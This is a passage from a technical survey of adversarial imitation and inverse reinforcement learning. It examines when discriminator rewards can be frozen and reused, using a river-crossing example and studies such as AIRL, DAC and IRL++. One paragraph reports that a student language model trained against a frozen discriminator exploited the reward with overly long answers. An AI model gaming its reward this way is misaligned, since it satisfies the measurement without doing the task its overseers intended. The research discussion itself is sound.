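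Diwan and colleagues measured how much such rewards vary. They used Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a relative of GAIL that trains simulated humanoids to move like people in motion-capture recordings. They trained a walking policy on 2, 5 or 10 million samples, then stopped updating the policy and continued training only the discriminator. The rewards varied widely across repeated runs of the unchanged policy. Their range also differed greatly between the three stopping points and was narrower when the policy had trained for longer.

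The learner's movement can't have caused the variation during a pause. The discriminator may still have been approaching its optimum, or it may have fluctuated with each batch of data. Any reward would also produce some variation, because a policy that chooses actions partly at random visits different states on each run. The experiment is therefore evidence of a noisy reward, which is another possible explanation for failed retraining.

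The comparison between stopping points is closer to a test of learner dependence, but its result has two possible explanations. Diwan and colleagues suggest that the discriminator receives fewer unfamiliar motions as the learner approaches the expert. The log-ratio argument also predicts a smaller spread, because p/q gets closer to 1 everywhere. Even so, the comparison doesn't isolate the learner's effect, because the discriminators at later stopping points had trained for longer.

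In a smaller experiment, Diwan and colleagues held the input fixed. They used a maze where the expert followed an L-shaped route, and plotted AMP's rewards for the same moves out of one position at different times in training. The rewards changed. At several points in training, they also scored expert walking motions with increasing amounts of noise added. The average score fell as the noise increased, but scores varied widely at each noise level. Neither experiment trained a new agent on the saved rewards, so they don't show whether changes of this size would make retraining fail.

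Another of their experiments complicates the log-ratio account. They paused the policy and retrained the discriminator, which learned to separate the expert's motions from the learner's with 100% accuracy within 75 updates. Its output for the learner's motions fell to almost zero. Perfect separation suggests that the two sets of motions barely overlap, so p/q is close to zero on nearly everything the learner does. A fully trained discriminator would then give all of the learner's motions about the same low reward. A useful reward may therefore have to come from a discriminator that hasn't finished learning, and that reward will depend on the network and its training history as well as on p and q.

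### Tests that would separate the causes

Three tests could distinguish the explanations better than retraining alone. The predictions below follow from the arguments above.

| Possible cause | Score the same trajectories with rewards saved at different times | Train the old learner and a new agent on the frozen reward | Penalise a new agent for leaving the old learner's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
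| Reward follows the learner | Rankings change as the learner changes | Old learner improves, then gets worse; new agent goes wrong | New agent approaches the expert |
| Arbitrary values in unvisited states | Rankings of familiar trajectories stay stable | Old learner does well unless it strays; new agent may go wrong | New agent avoids the bad states |
| Overfitting to demonstrations | Recorded demonstrations score higher than fresh ones from the same expert | Both do well near the demonstrations and worse elsewhere | Helps only where the old learner does well |
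| Poor shaping | Rankings stay stable for trajectories with the same start | Old learner stays good; new agent improves slowly | New agent learns faster |
| Weak algorithm or unlucky seed | Rankings stay stable | Results vary between seeds or algorithms | Results still vary |

The scoring test should use whole trajectories, because shaping terms largely cancel over a trajectory but can make the rewards for single steps look very different. It also needs a control for noise, which Diwan and colleagues' pause could provide. The experimenter would copy the discriminator halfway through training, then pause the learner for one copy and let it continue for the other. After the same number of updates to each copy, any extra change in the second copy's rankings would be due to changes in the learner. The maze experiment is a partial version of this test, because it uses only one position and has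 no paused copy.

The river example gives a specific prediction for the second test. If the late learner, which takes the bridge on 80% of trips, trains on the frozen log-ratio reward in small steps, its bridge use should first approach the expert's 70%, then drop below it as the learner drifts towards always taking the ferry. Its true return would rise and then fall. A correct reward with poor shaping would not cause the fall.

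*BC-IRL* reports a version of this comparison with AIRL's reward on the robot arm. In the original setting, the old learner and a new agent did equally well, so there was no failure to explain. With starts and goals just outside the original region, the old learner succeeded 74% of the time without more training, but only 5% after further training on the frozen reward. A new agent trained on the same reward succeeded every time, so the reward allowed success. The old learner's drop therefore looks like an optimisation problem, perhaps because its behaviour had become too fixed for it to explore. Learner dependence alone would not predict that the new agent would do better.

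The penalty test does not separate the two explanations, because staying close to the old learner protects a new agent from both arbitrary values and a moving reward. Changing the policy named in the penalty would separate them. In the river example, the reward learned against the late learner reproduces the expert's split of 70%, 20% and 10% across the three crossings if the KL penalty names that learner. If the penalty instead names a different learner that is as close to the expert as the late learner is, but has a split of 60%, 25% and 15%, the same reward produces about 45%, 29% and 26%. That is further from the expert than either learner was. If arbitrary values were the only problem, either learner should work about equally well in the penalty, as long as both avoid the ford.

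Arenz and Neumann compared imitation with and without a KL penalty, but they kept updating the reward. The language-model studies used frozen rewards, but they started new runs from the original model, not from a learner that had trained against a discriminator. A direct test would save an adversarial reward, its learner, and a second learner of similar skill, then train new agents with that reward, penalizing some for moving away from the first learner and others for moving away from the second.

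## When should the reward be frozen?

An adversarial run produces many rewards, and the experimenter has to decide which one to keep. Experimenters usually keep the last one, because it comes with the best learner. But if the reward depends on the difference between the expert and the current learner, an earlier one may be more useful, because that difference was still large.

### Early and late rewards

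In the river example, an agent that maximises the frozen early reward always takes the bridge, while one that maximises the frozen late reward always takes the ferry. When the learner imitates the expert perfectly, all three rewards are zero.

With an entropy bonus of weight 1, a new agent chooses each crossing with probability proportional to p/q. Trained on the early reward, it takes the bridge on 75% of trips, the tunnel on 21% and the ferry on 4%, close to the expert's 70%, 20% and 10%. Trained on the late reward, it takes the bridge on about 21%, the tunnel on 32% and the ferry on 48%. The early reward is therefore much better for training a new agent, even though the learner it was trained against took the bridge on only a fifth of its trips.

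A late reward can also be too weak, even when it ranks the crossings in the right order. Suppose the early learner moves straight towards the expert and gets nine-tenths of the way, to (0.65, 0.20, 0.15). The rewards are then 0.07, 0 and −0.41, in the same order as at the start. An agent without an entropy bonus would still always take the bridge. With the bonus, the rewards are too small to affect the agent's choices much, and it takes the three crossings on about 39%, 36% and 24% of trips.

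By this arithmetic, the best time to freeze the reward in the crossing example would be the very beginning. A learner that chose each crossing a third of the time would give a reward of log p plus a constant, which is exactly what a density-aware discriminator is designed to produce. In tasks with many states, however, an untrained learner visits few of them. A robot that falls over within a second provides no examples of slightly clumsy walking, so the discriminator only has to distinguish upright from fallen. Its scores for two nearly good gaits are a by-product of that distinction and may rank them in the wrong order.

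*Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes how the discriminator can also quickly become overconfident early in training, when the learner's movements are far from the expert's. It then classifies everything correctly and gives the policy almost no gradient.

Some evidence favours freezing the reward early, though it comes from related methods that don't use an adversarial discriminator. In McKinney and colleagues' preference experiments on HalfCheetah, shorter policy training produced more reusable rewards. *GRACE* obtained useful rewards for small mazes by comparing the expert only with random behaviour.

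The policy is poor early in training, but the experimenter can save the reward at that point and keep training both the reward and the policy to get a better policy. The saved reward and policy need to come from the same point in training only if a new agent will train with a KL penalty relative to the old learner's policy.

### What a flat discriminator pays

When imitation is perfect, the discriminator's output D is ½ everywhere. What a new agent learns from D then depends on the formula that converts it into a reward.

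| Reward formula | Reward per step at D = ½ | Effect on a new agent |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | +0.69 | Prolongs the episode |
| log D | −0.69 | Ends the episode quickly |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | None |

Suppose an agent can finish a task in 10 steps or wander until a limit of 100 steps, and the discriminator's output D is 0.5 at every step. Without discounting, the reward −log(1 − D) totals 6.9 for finishing and 69 for wandering. With log D as the reward, the totals are −6.9 and −69.

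*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) used such a constant discriminator as a control in small grid environments. With the log D reward, agents still learned to complete the simpler tasks, although the demonstrations had no influence on their reward. This is because an agent that gets a higher return by ending the episode has to reach the goal when the goal is the only exit. In environments with other exits, such as a wrong door, GAIL with the log D reward learned worse policies even when its discriminator was being trained.

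On a robot like Hopper, the bias of GAIL's reward formula towards staying upright may be enough to give a new agent a respectable true return. Retraining tests therefore need a control with a constant reward.

The bias also affects discriminators that are far from flat. Jena and colleagues consider a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for every expert action and zero for any other. An agent could follow the expert until one step before the goal, then alternate between wrong and right actions forever. Its return would be at least as high as for finishing if γ ≥ 1 − γ². This holds for any discount factor γ above about 0.62, and most experiments use values close to 1. If wrong actions receive −R instead, as log D − log(1 − D) allows, finishing always gives a higher return.

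### Why the discriminator goes flat

*Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi and colleagues, 2017) explains why an ordinary discriminator can't keep its information at the optimum. Suppose the generator already matches the data, but the discriminator still scores some samples above others. These scores are the generator's only training signal, so it moves towards the higher-scoring samples and stops matching the data. The two can only reach equilibrium if all samples get the same score.

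Their solution adds a second signal, K, which depends on the generator's distribution q. Writing c for the cost that the discriminator assigns, the game becomes

max over c, min over q, of E_q[c] − E_p[c] + K(q)

At its optimum, the generator matches the data, and the slope of K balances the slope of the cost. For any sample that occurs in the data, the cost is therefore minus the slope of K at q = p, plus a constant. The choice of K decides what the discriminator remembers:

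- If K is the negative entropy, the cost is −log p. In the river example, that is 0.36 for the bridge, 1.61 for the tunnel and 2.30 for the ferry.
- If K is half the sum of squared probabilities, the cost is −p, or −0.70, −0.20 and −0.10.
- If K is constant, all three crossings cost the same.

The optimum includes an extra cost, which can be any nonnegative number, for samples that never occur in the data. With a constant K, the ford that nobody uses may therefore have a cost no higher than the bridge's.

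The entropy version suggests that an entropy bonus for the learner might keep GAIL's reward informative too. Dai and colleagues warn that adding K to the original GAN game does not give both a matching generator and an informative discriminator. The one-state example shows why. If an ordinary discriminator stays at its optimum while the learner receives an entropy bonus of weight λ, they come to rest when

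q is proportional to p^(1/(1+λ)), and reward = λ/(1+λ) × log p + constant

With λ = 1, the learner takes the three crossings on about 52%, 28% and 20% of trips, and the reward keeps half of log p. A new agent trained on this reward with the same bonus would settle on the same split, while one with half the bonus would reproduce the expert exactly. With λ = 0.01, the learner copies the expert almost perfectly, but the reward keeps only about 1% of log p. The difference between bridge and ferry shrinks from 1.95 in log p to 0.02 in the reward, which is small enough for a little noise in the discriminator to hide.

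Real runs may never get close to the flat limit. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD), in which a student language model learns to imitate a teacher's answers. A discriminator compares the two models' answers to the same prompt, and its score is the student's reward. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best such score is again a log-ratio, up to a constant for each prompt. In one of the paper's GAD runs, the discriminator picked out the teacher's answer 89% of the time on average over 748 updates. Its accuracy fell below chance at six updates but did not settle at 50%. A late reward in such a run still contains a strong signal, though the signal may have little to do with answer quality.

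### The last reward or an average

Game theory supports keeping the average of the rewards from the whole run if both sides have low *regret*, meaning that neither could have done much better over the run by making one fixed choice throughout. Let f₁, f₂, … be the rewards, π₁, π₂, … the learners and f̄ the average reward.

1. The reward side could have played the zero reward in every round, for a gap of zero between expert and learner. If its regret is at most ε₁, the actual gap, J(expert, fₜ) − J(πₜ, fₜ), averages at least −ε₁.
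2. If the policy side's regret is at most ε₂, no fixed policy would have earned more than ε₂ above the learners' average.
3. Expected return adds up across rewards, so a fixed policy's average return over all the fₜ equals its return under f̄.

Combining these gives, for every policy π,

J(π, f̄) ≤ J(expert, f̄) + ε₁ + ε₂

The expert is therefore nearly optimal under the averaged reward. No such bound holds for the last reward, because low regret only constrains averages.

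However, the guarantee is weak. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies it, and the proof only needs the reward side to do about as well as that zero reward. The inequality also doesn't constrain how other high-scoring policies behave, so a new agent could match the expert's return under f̄ while behaving completely differently. There is also no proof that neural networks trained by small gradient steps achieve low regret.

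A full inner loop gives a stronger result. Each learner is then optimal for its reward, so J(πₜ, fₜ) is the best return available in that round. The amount by which it exceeds the expert's return averages at most ε₁, so in at least one round the excess is no larger than ε₁. The algorithm can identify this round because it has measured the returns. Sapora and colleagues call this best-iterate convergence and prefer classical methods for retraining because of it. The zero reward would still meet this bound, but the experimenter at least ends up with a single reward on which even an optimal learner beats the expert by no more than ε₁.

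The result of averaging also depends on which rewards are averaged. In the river example, the early and late rewards average to 0.56, 0.14 and −0.55, which puts the bridge first again. Averaging the late reward with the one learned against the learner that errs in the opposite direction, (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), gives 0.01, 0.03 and 0.14, which puts the ferry first.

This happens because averaging log-ratios compares the expert with the geometric mean of the learners. The two learners take the ferry on 5% and 15% of trips, so their ordinary mean equals the expert's 10%, but their geometric mean is 8.7%. A useful average therefore needs some early rewards, and in a long training run these may be a small share of all the rewards.

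### Training against a frozen discriminator

Ye and colleagues compared a frozen discriminator with one that kept learning. For the frozen version, they fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers for one epoch, then paused it and trained the discriminator on the student's output for two epochs. They then froze the discriminator and resumed training the student. After about 300 steps, the student began to exploit the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas the teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. With GAD's continually updated discriminator, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

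This is close to one of the tests proposed above, in which the old learner trains on the reward learned against it. The student eventually went wrong, as the log-ratio argument predicts. Arbitrary discriminator scores for long answers would also explain the result, since answers that long were probably rare when the discriminator was trained. The frozen discriminator had also trained for two epochs against an unchanging student, so it may have overfitted more than GAD's did. Freezing GAD's own discriminator at several points would be a cleaner comparison.

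The penalty for moving away from a reference model had a weight of only 0.001, which seems to have been too small to keep the student close to that model. A weak penalty also let the late learner overshoot in the river example.

GAD's students drifted in the same direction, though much less. The three Qwen students averaged between 414 and 439 tokens on the main test set, about 26% to 33% more than the teacher. Updating the discriminator may correct such a drift before it goes far. But these results are only about the students trained alongside it, so they don't show whether GAD's final discriminator could train a new student.

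Freezing the reward is safer when little optimisation follows. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses a discriminator to score several answers from a language model and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the model's weights. When the method trains the model instead, it keeps refitting the discriminator, because one fitted only to the initial policy can reward cues that no longer distinguish the model's answers from the demonstrations.

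The benefit of reranking the late learner's trips with its frozen log-ratio reward disappears quickly as the number of samples grows. If the driver picks the higher-scoring of two sampled crossings, the split becomes 64%, 26% and 10%, which is closer to the expert's split than the learner's was. With ten samples, the split becomes 11%, 49% and 40%.

Even an ordinary adversarial loop freezes its reward briefly between discriminator updates. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a single discriminator update per policy step can leave the reward noisy and exploitable. Its method therefore takes several discriminator steps per policy update and limits how large the reward can get.

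Some animation methods deliberately reuse an old discriminator. *Learning Physics-Based Full-Body Human Reaching and Grasping from Brief Walking References* (2025) first trains a low-level policy to imitate recorded motion. A high-level policy then learns new tasks by choosing inputs for the low-level one, and the discriminator from the first stage provides an extra reward for natural movement. This setup favours reuse because a task reward defines the goal and the low-level policy limits how far the movements can stray from the recorded motion.

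### Choosing the stopping point

Zhu and Wang (2026) found in *TAD* that discriminator accuracy, which seems a natural guide to when to freeze the reward, did not predict how well the learner did. They trained a robot-arm policy to imitate a stronger one, using a discriminator in place of a task reward in their main runs. The learner started with a success rate of 26.2%. In one configuration, discriminator accuracy approached 99.8% and the learner reached 25.4%. In two others, accuracy was between about 70% and 80% and the learner stayed at about 26%. A later run used the same discriminator recipe as one of these but a much higher learning rate for the learner, which reached 68.8%. These runs also differed in other settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

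The learner's own success curve isn't a reliable guide either. When Zhu and Wang replaced the reward with random noise, success during training still peaked at 42%, though this figure isn't directly comparable with the others because the student was sampling its actions at random. An experimenter who froze the reward at the peak of such a curve might just be picking a moment when the learner got lucky.

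The most direct method would be to save the reward at points throughout a run and train new agents on each saved version. No published study appears to have done this for an adversarial discriminator. Sapora and colleagues, for example, trained new agents only on the final reward. The test would take a lot of compute, because each saved reward needs several full training runs with different seeds.

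A check that takes much less compute could rule out some bad candidates first. The experimenter would save trajectories from old learners and score them with each saved reward. In the river example, the late reward gives the early learner's trips an average of 0.45, compared with 0.03 for the expert's and −0.03 for the late learner's. A reward that scores a clearly worse learner above the expert is unsafe to reuse. Passing the check would prove little, since a new agent might still find behaviour that no old learner tried.

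### Stopping episodes instead of training

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (TRAIL; Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) uses "early stopping" in a different sense. Its *actor early stopping* ends the learner's individual episodes early, while the discriminator keeps training.

When the learner succeeds at lifting a block, its images of the lifted block are still labelled as non-expert behaviour in the discriminator's training data. The discriminator can no longer use the lifted block to distinguish the learner from the expert, so it relies on irrelevant details such as the positions of other objects. This makes the reward less informative, and the learner gets worse.

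Ending the episode around the point of success keeps most of those images out of the learner's data. Suppose the block is in the air in half of the expert's images but in only 5% of the images in the learner's shortened recordings. The log-ratio for a lifted block then stays at 2.3, however good the learner becomes. The method keeps the reward from going flat by changing the learner's recorded visitation distribution.

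Żołna and colleagues compared three stopping rules on simulated tasks with a robot arm: lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it. Stopping according to the true task reward worked best, but imitation methods don't normally have access to that reward. An adaptive rule restarted the episode once the discriminator's score had exceeded the episode's median for ten steps in a row, and agents trained with it reached human performance on all three tasks. A fixed limit could also work well, but no single limit suited every task.

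Actor early stopping was not enough once the scene contained two irrelevant blocks. GAIL with early stopping scored about 30 out of a possible 200, compared with about 165 without the extra blocks. Its discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. Consistent with overfitting, it gave those demonstrations scores close to 1 but scored 25 new ones below ½, as if they came from the learner.

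The full TRAIL method also requires that the discriminator be unable to distinguish the expert's first few images from the learner's, since neither has done anything relevant to the task by then. With the extra blocks, this raised the score to about 180, and the discriminator gave old and new demonstrations similar ratings. That makes its reward more promising to freeze, although these scores come from the learner that trained alongside it.

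## What changes when the discriminator also sees older learners?

Actor early stopping keeps the reward informative by changing what goes into the learner's recordings. A *policy buffer* can have a similar effect by storing recorded trajectories from earlier versions of the learner. The discriminator then has to distinguish the expert's behaviour from everything in the buffer, not just from the current learner's behaviour.

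Suppose the store holds equal amounts of data from n learners, with visitation distributions q₁ to qₙ. Random samples from it then follow the mixture

m = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

The earlier calculation of the best discriminator still works with m in place of q. The best discriminator now outputs p/(p + m), and the log-ratio reward becomes log(p/m).

This reward still depends on the learners, but each new one has less influence. When data from the next learner arrive, the mixture moves by

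(qₙ₊₁ − m) / (n + 1)

In a run with 2,441 reward updates, as in the walking-robot experiments, the last learner would supply only 0.04% of the store.

### The river crossing with a store

The table compares the reward learned against the late learner alone with the reward learned against an equal mixture of the early and late learners.

| | Bridge | Tunnel | Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, p | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
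| Late learner, q₂ | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Reward against q₂ | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Equal mixture, m | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| Reward against m | 0.34 | 0.13 | −1.18 |

With the mixture, the rewards again rank the three crossings in the expert's order. A new agent with an entropy bonus of weight 1 would take them on about 49%, 40% and 11% of trips. This is much closer to the expert's split than the 21%, 32% and 48% that the late reward produces, though it still doesn't match.

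The order returns because the early learner took the ferry far too often, which outweighs the late learner taking it slightly too rarely. The result therefore depends on how much of the stored data comes from the early learner. The bridge has the highest reward only if that share is above about 35%. Between 5% and 35% the tunnel has the highest reward, and below 5% the ferry does. If a run spent its first tenth with the early learner and the rest with the late one, the tunnel would have the highest reward even if the store kept everything. A store limited to the last 20 iterations, like the one Fu and colleagues used for AIRL, would contain no data from the early learner by the end of a long run.

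Storing several good learners doesn't help either. An equal mixture of the late learner and the learner that errs in the opposite direction, (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), equals the expert's distribution, so the reward is zero everywhere. The useful data come from learners that were clearly worse than the expert.

Early data also make the reward fade more slowly once imitation succeeds. If nine-tenths of the store came from a learner that matched the expert perfectly and one-tenth from the early learner, the rewards would be 0.07, 0 and −0.41, which are weak but in the right order. Without the store, they would all be zero.

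A reward that is better for training a new agent can be worse for finishing the imitation. The late learner already takes the bridge too often, but the mixture takes it too seldom, so the new reward encourages more bridge trips. With the same KL penalty as before, one update would now raise the late learner's bridge use from 80% to 86%, whereas under the old reward it made the learner match the expert exactly.

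### Reusing data to train the policy

SAC and other *off-policy* algorithms also train the policy itself on old data, so they need less new interaction. This works even if the discriminator doesn't use old data, and a discriminator can use a policy buffer while the policy trains with PPO.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) used stored data to train both the discriminator and the policy. Its algorithm, DAC, trains the policy with TD3, an off-policy algorithm. Rewards saved with the data would be out of date, so DAC recalculates them with the latest discriminator each time it samples the data. GAIL could need up to 25 million steps of interaction to converge. DAC reduced the required interaction by a factor of 10 on average, and it outperformed GAIL on every simulated robot tested when both had a million steps.

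DAC's discriminator compares the expert with the whole store. To recover the comparison with the current learner, Kostrikov and colleagues would have had to weight each stored state and action by

q(s, a) / m(s, a)

They left these weights out because the two frequencies are hard to estimate and the weights could make training noisy. They found that the algorithm worked well without them.

Apart from any effect on noise, omitting the importance weights changes which learners the reward depends on, which matters if the reward will be reused. In the river example, the weights for the late learner would be 1.6 for the bridge, 0.86 for the tunnel and 0.15 for the ferry. Applying them would turn the mixture back into q₂, and the reward would rank the ferry first again. A policy buffer with exact importance weights gives the discriminator more data but leaves its reward just as dependent on the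 current learner.

Kostrikov and colleagues judged DAC by the policy trained alongside the discriminator, so their results don't show whether a new agent could use the reward. They also ran a control on Hopper in which an untrained discriminator always output ½, so GAIL's formula gave a constant reward. Without using any demonstrations, the resulting policy scored about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and higher than behaviour cloning's.

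Leaving out the weights also means that the policy tries to make the whole store resemble the expert's demonstrations, as *Learning from Guided Play* (2021) describes. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the policy itself is then no longer guaranteed to match the expert, especially when the store differs greatly from current behaviour.

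Their solution is to make the mixture the imitator. At the start of each episode, the final agent picks one of its saved policies at random and follows it for the whole episode. Each new policy enters the mixture with weight α, and the weights of all older policies are multiplied by 1 − α. The discriminator's samples from the store use the same weights, so it is trained on exactly the mixture that the final agent uses. On five simulated control tasks, with three random seeds per task, this method imitated better than DAC overall.

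These weights suit imitation, but they remove the early data that a reusable reward needs. If α were 0.1 and every learner after the first behaved like the late learner in the river example, the early learner's share would fall below 35% after 10 rounds, and the tunnel would rank first. After 29 rounds, the ferry would rank first. Chang and colleagues didn't train new agents on the final reward.

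### Which learner's probabilities belong in the formula?

A density-aware discriminator needs more care because it contains the learner's probabilities and also trains on the learner's data. If the data come from a mixture of policies, the probabilities must come from the same mixture. In a footnote, Finn and colleagues suggest combining the densities of all the past policies that supplied samples.

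Suppose the experimenter trains on the equal mixture but puts only the late learner's probabilities into the formula. The best discriminator still has to output p/(p + m), so the learned function becomes

f = log p + log(q₂ / m)

and the learner is back in the part of the discriminator that was supposed to describe only the expert. For the three crossings, f is 0.11, −1.76 and −4.17, while log p is −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. The order is still right, but the gap between bridge and ferry has more than doubled. With the standard entropy bonus, a new agent would take the bridge on 86% of trips and the ferry on only 1%.

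The correction is straightforward for whole trajectories. The experimenter saves the old policies and averages the probabilities they give to each trajectory. AIRL judges single steps, so it needs the mixture's probability of an action in a particular state:

m(a|s) = Σᵢ qᵢ(s) πᵢ(a|s) / Σᵢ qᵢ(s)

Each old policy is weighted by how often it reached that state, which the saved policies don't record. A plain average of their action probabilities ignores these weights, so it is only an approximation. Even with exact values, f would still contain log(p(s)/m(s)), the same kind of term that made the reward depend on the learner when AIRL was trained without a store.

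### Video games and off-policy AIRL

Two studies trained AIRL's discriminator on more data or older data, but neither isolates the effect of including data from much earlier learners. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) tried to extend AIRL to games, where the input is an image. They suspected that the discriminator was overfitting because each update used only 1,024 steps of the learner's behaviour, so they trained it on the last k batches instead.

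In Catcher, where a paddle has to catch falling blocks, the larger dataset brought the learner close to the expert. In the racing game Enduro, the original version scored zero, the same as random play. With the larger dataset, the learner scored some points, but the expert scored more than 400.

Tucker and colleagues checked for overfitting by showing the discriminator new trajectories from the same expert. It should have misclassified them about half the time, and higher error rates indicated overfitting. Larger datasets greatly reduced this error rate in both games. On Enduro, compressing the images before the discriminator saw them reduced it even more, but dataset size had a greater effect on the learner's score. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the larger dataset may have helped in ways other than reducing overfitting.

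One possible explanation is the extra policy training. Collecting k batches took k steps of policy training for each discriminator update, so the learner had longer to optimise each reward. The dataset also covered only the short period since the last discriminator update, so the experiment is a poor test of keeping data from early learners. The scores are for the policy trained jointly with the discriminator.

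Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did reuse the reward. He combined DAC's store with AIRL's discriminator and trained the policy with SAC. The discriminator drew its samples from the store but used only the current policy's probabilities, which is the mismatch described above. He chose the best of four versions in a test with a single seed. That version trained the policy directly on a state-only reward, without the shaping term. It imitated better than DAC on Hopper and Walker and about as well on HalfCheetah and Ant.

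He then used the reward in the two transfer tasks from the original AIRL paper, with ten seeds. In the maze with the moved wall, the agent reached the goal but its performance varied widely. Transfer failed on the disabled ant, where the original AIRL had partly succeeded.

Arnob continued training the policy that had already learned the original task, so this test differed from training a new agent from scratch. He notes that such a policy explores little. In the maze, starting episodes from points along an expert agent's path improved the results and made them less variable, so exploration was at least part of the difficulty there. On the ant, the failure could have come from the reward, the old policy or both.

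### PPO to learn the reward, SAC to use it

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues argue that the best algorithm for imitation is a bad choice for learning a transferable reward. In four simulated robot tasks, AIRL learned faster and imitated better with SAC than with PPO. They also gave the SAC learner several policy updates per discriminator update, so SAC alone may not account for the whole improvement.

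As mentioned earlier, they blame SAC's entropy bonus, which adds an extra term to the learned reward. If the true reward depends only on the state, the expert maximises it without an entropy bonus, and a SAC learner ends up with the expert's policy π, the learned reward must be

true reward + shaping + γα × average of log π(a′|s′)

where α is now the weight of the entropy bonus, and the average is over the next state and action. The average log-probability is minus the policy's entropy, so the extra term cancels SAC's bonus for acting randomly in the next state. In the city, a road leading to a junction where the expert uses four exits equally often would lose 1.39γα. The deduction makes sense while the agent faces the same choices. If the city rebuilds the junction, the reward still contains a deduction for the expert's old habits there.

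The theorem may explain less than it seems to. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, where an expert with a single best action in each state always takes it. That action has probability 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the extra term disappears. The theorem therefore matters only when the expert is indifferent between several actions. A SAC learner couldn't exactly match a completely predictable expert anyway.

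The experiments give better support for the practical advice. Across five transfers, Zhang and colleagues found, as did a later study by an overlapping group, that rewards learned with PPO transferred well when SAC trained the new policy, and rewards learned with SAC did not. The SAC rewards did badly whichever algorithm trained the new policy.

For one maze reward and one ant reward, they also tested five random checkpoints from near the end of training along with the final one, and all of them transferred well. This is a partial version of the test proposed earlier, in which new agents train on rewards saved throughout a run. The maze checkpoints came from the last fifth of training and the ant checkpoints from the last tenth, so the results don't show whether an earlier reward would have transferred better, but they do show that a late reward's transfer need not depend on exactly when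 it was saved. If small changes in the learner's remaining errors had been reordering the rewards, as in the river example, some of these checkpoints should have failed to transfer.

To separate the effect of the entropy bonus from that of using old data, Zhang and colleagues tried TD3, an off-policy algorithm without the bonus. Its imitation results in a maze varied greatly across ten seeds. They attribute this to vanishing gradients, because the learner's initial behaviour barely overlapped with the expert's and a policy without randomness explored too little to close the gap. The comparison therefore did not test reward transfer.

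### IRL++

Sapora and colleagues provide the best evidence on policy buffers, because they kept PPO as the learner's algorithm and changed only what the discriminator trained on. The buffer is one part of IRL++, their repair for the rewards that failed to train new walking robots. IRL++ also uses several learners and discriminators, and occasionally restarts the learners:

```
start with five learners, five discriminators and empty stores
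repeat:
    add each learner's new trajectories to its store
    take a gradient step on each discriminator:
        up on the expert's data,
        down on all the stored data from its own learner
    reward ← average of the five discriminators
    take a small PPO step on each learner, using this reward
    occasionally restart a learner from random weights
        (less often as training goes on)
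return the averaged reward
```

The buffer should keep a discriminator from losing distinctions it made earlier, such as the difference between stumbling and walking. Averaging across discriminators should reduce the effect of one giving a very high value to a state its learner never visited, and separate learners give the discriminators different states to train on. Restarts expose the discriminators to beginners' behaviour, which a new agent will also produce.

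In the river example, restarts would also stop late learners from filling the store, because each one adds more data from a poor learner. But restarts become rarer over time, so most of the late data would still come from good learners.

Sapora and colleagues compare the buffer to *follow the regularised leader*, a strategy from game theory that picks the reward that would have done best against all the learners so far, after a penalty on extreme choices. The usual gradient step instead adjusts the previous reward in response to the latest learner. Both have low regret in theory, but earlier work on imitation sometimes found that using the full history was more stable.

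The correlation between the learned and true rewards measures each part's contribution. The L2 penalty in the table discourages large values in the reward network.

| Buffer | Restarts | L2 penalty | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| No | No | Yes | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.39 | 0.61 |
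| Yes | No | Yes | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.41 | 0.67 |

With one learner, the buffer raised the correlation in all four comparisons, by 0.15 on average. The standard errors were mostly around 0.1, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. With five learners, the average gain was 0.09. The buffer raised the correlation a great deal when used alone and somewhat in the full method, but made almost no difference in the other two comparisons.

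Restarts helped in every comparison. With five learners, they raised the correlation by 0.35 on average. Using five learners instead of one raised it by about 0.25. The buffer and the restarts both give the discriminator examples of poor behaviour, which may be why adding a buffer to five restarted learners without the L2 penalty changed the correlation only from 0.63 to 0.61.

The success of restarts without a buffer is harder to explain by the log-ratio alone. Restarts were rare by the end of training, so the discriminators should have gone back to detecting the remaining errors of good learners. But the discriminators' learning rate fell almost to zero over the run, so late learners may have had too little influence to overwrite what the discriminators had learned from beginners.

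The correlations could also overstate how much restarts help, because Sapora and colleagues calculated them on states the learner visited, and a recently restarted learner visits a wider range of states. A reward that only separates falling from walking could have a high correlation even if it couldn't rank two good gaits. The buffer doesn't directly change which states the learner visits, so this objection applies less to its smaller gains.

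Training new agents on the IRL++ reward tests the whole combination more directly. With enough time, these agents did much better than agents trained on the original reward, though they learned slowly on Walker and Ant. New agents using this reward also outperformed behaviour cloning when the environment replaced 5% of their actions with random ones, and when the experimenters altered the lengths of the robots' limbs. Behaviour cloning is a weak baseline in the second case, because it copies movements made for a different body.

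## Can the reward be kept from moving in the first place?

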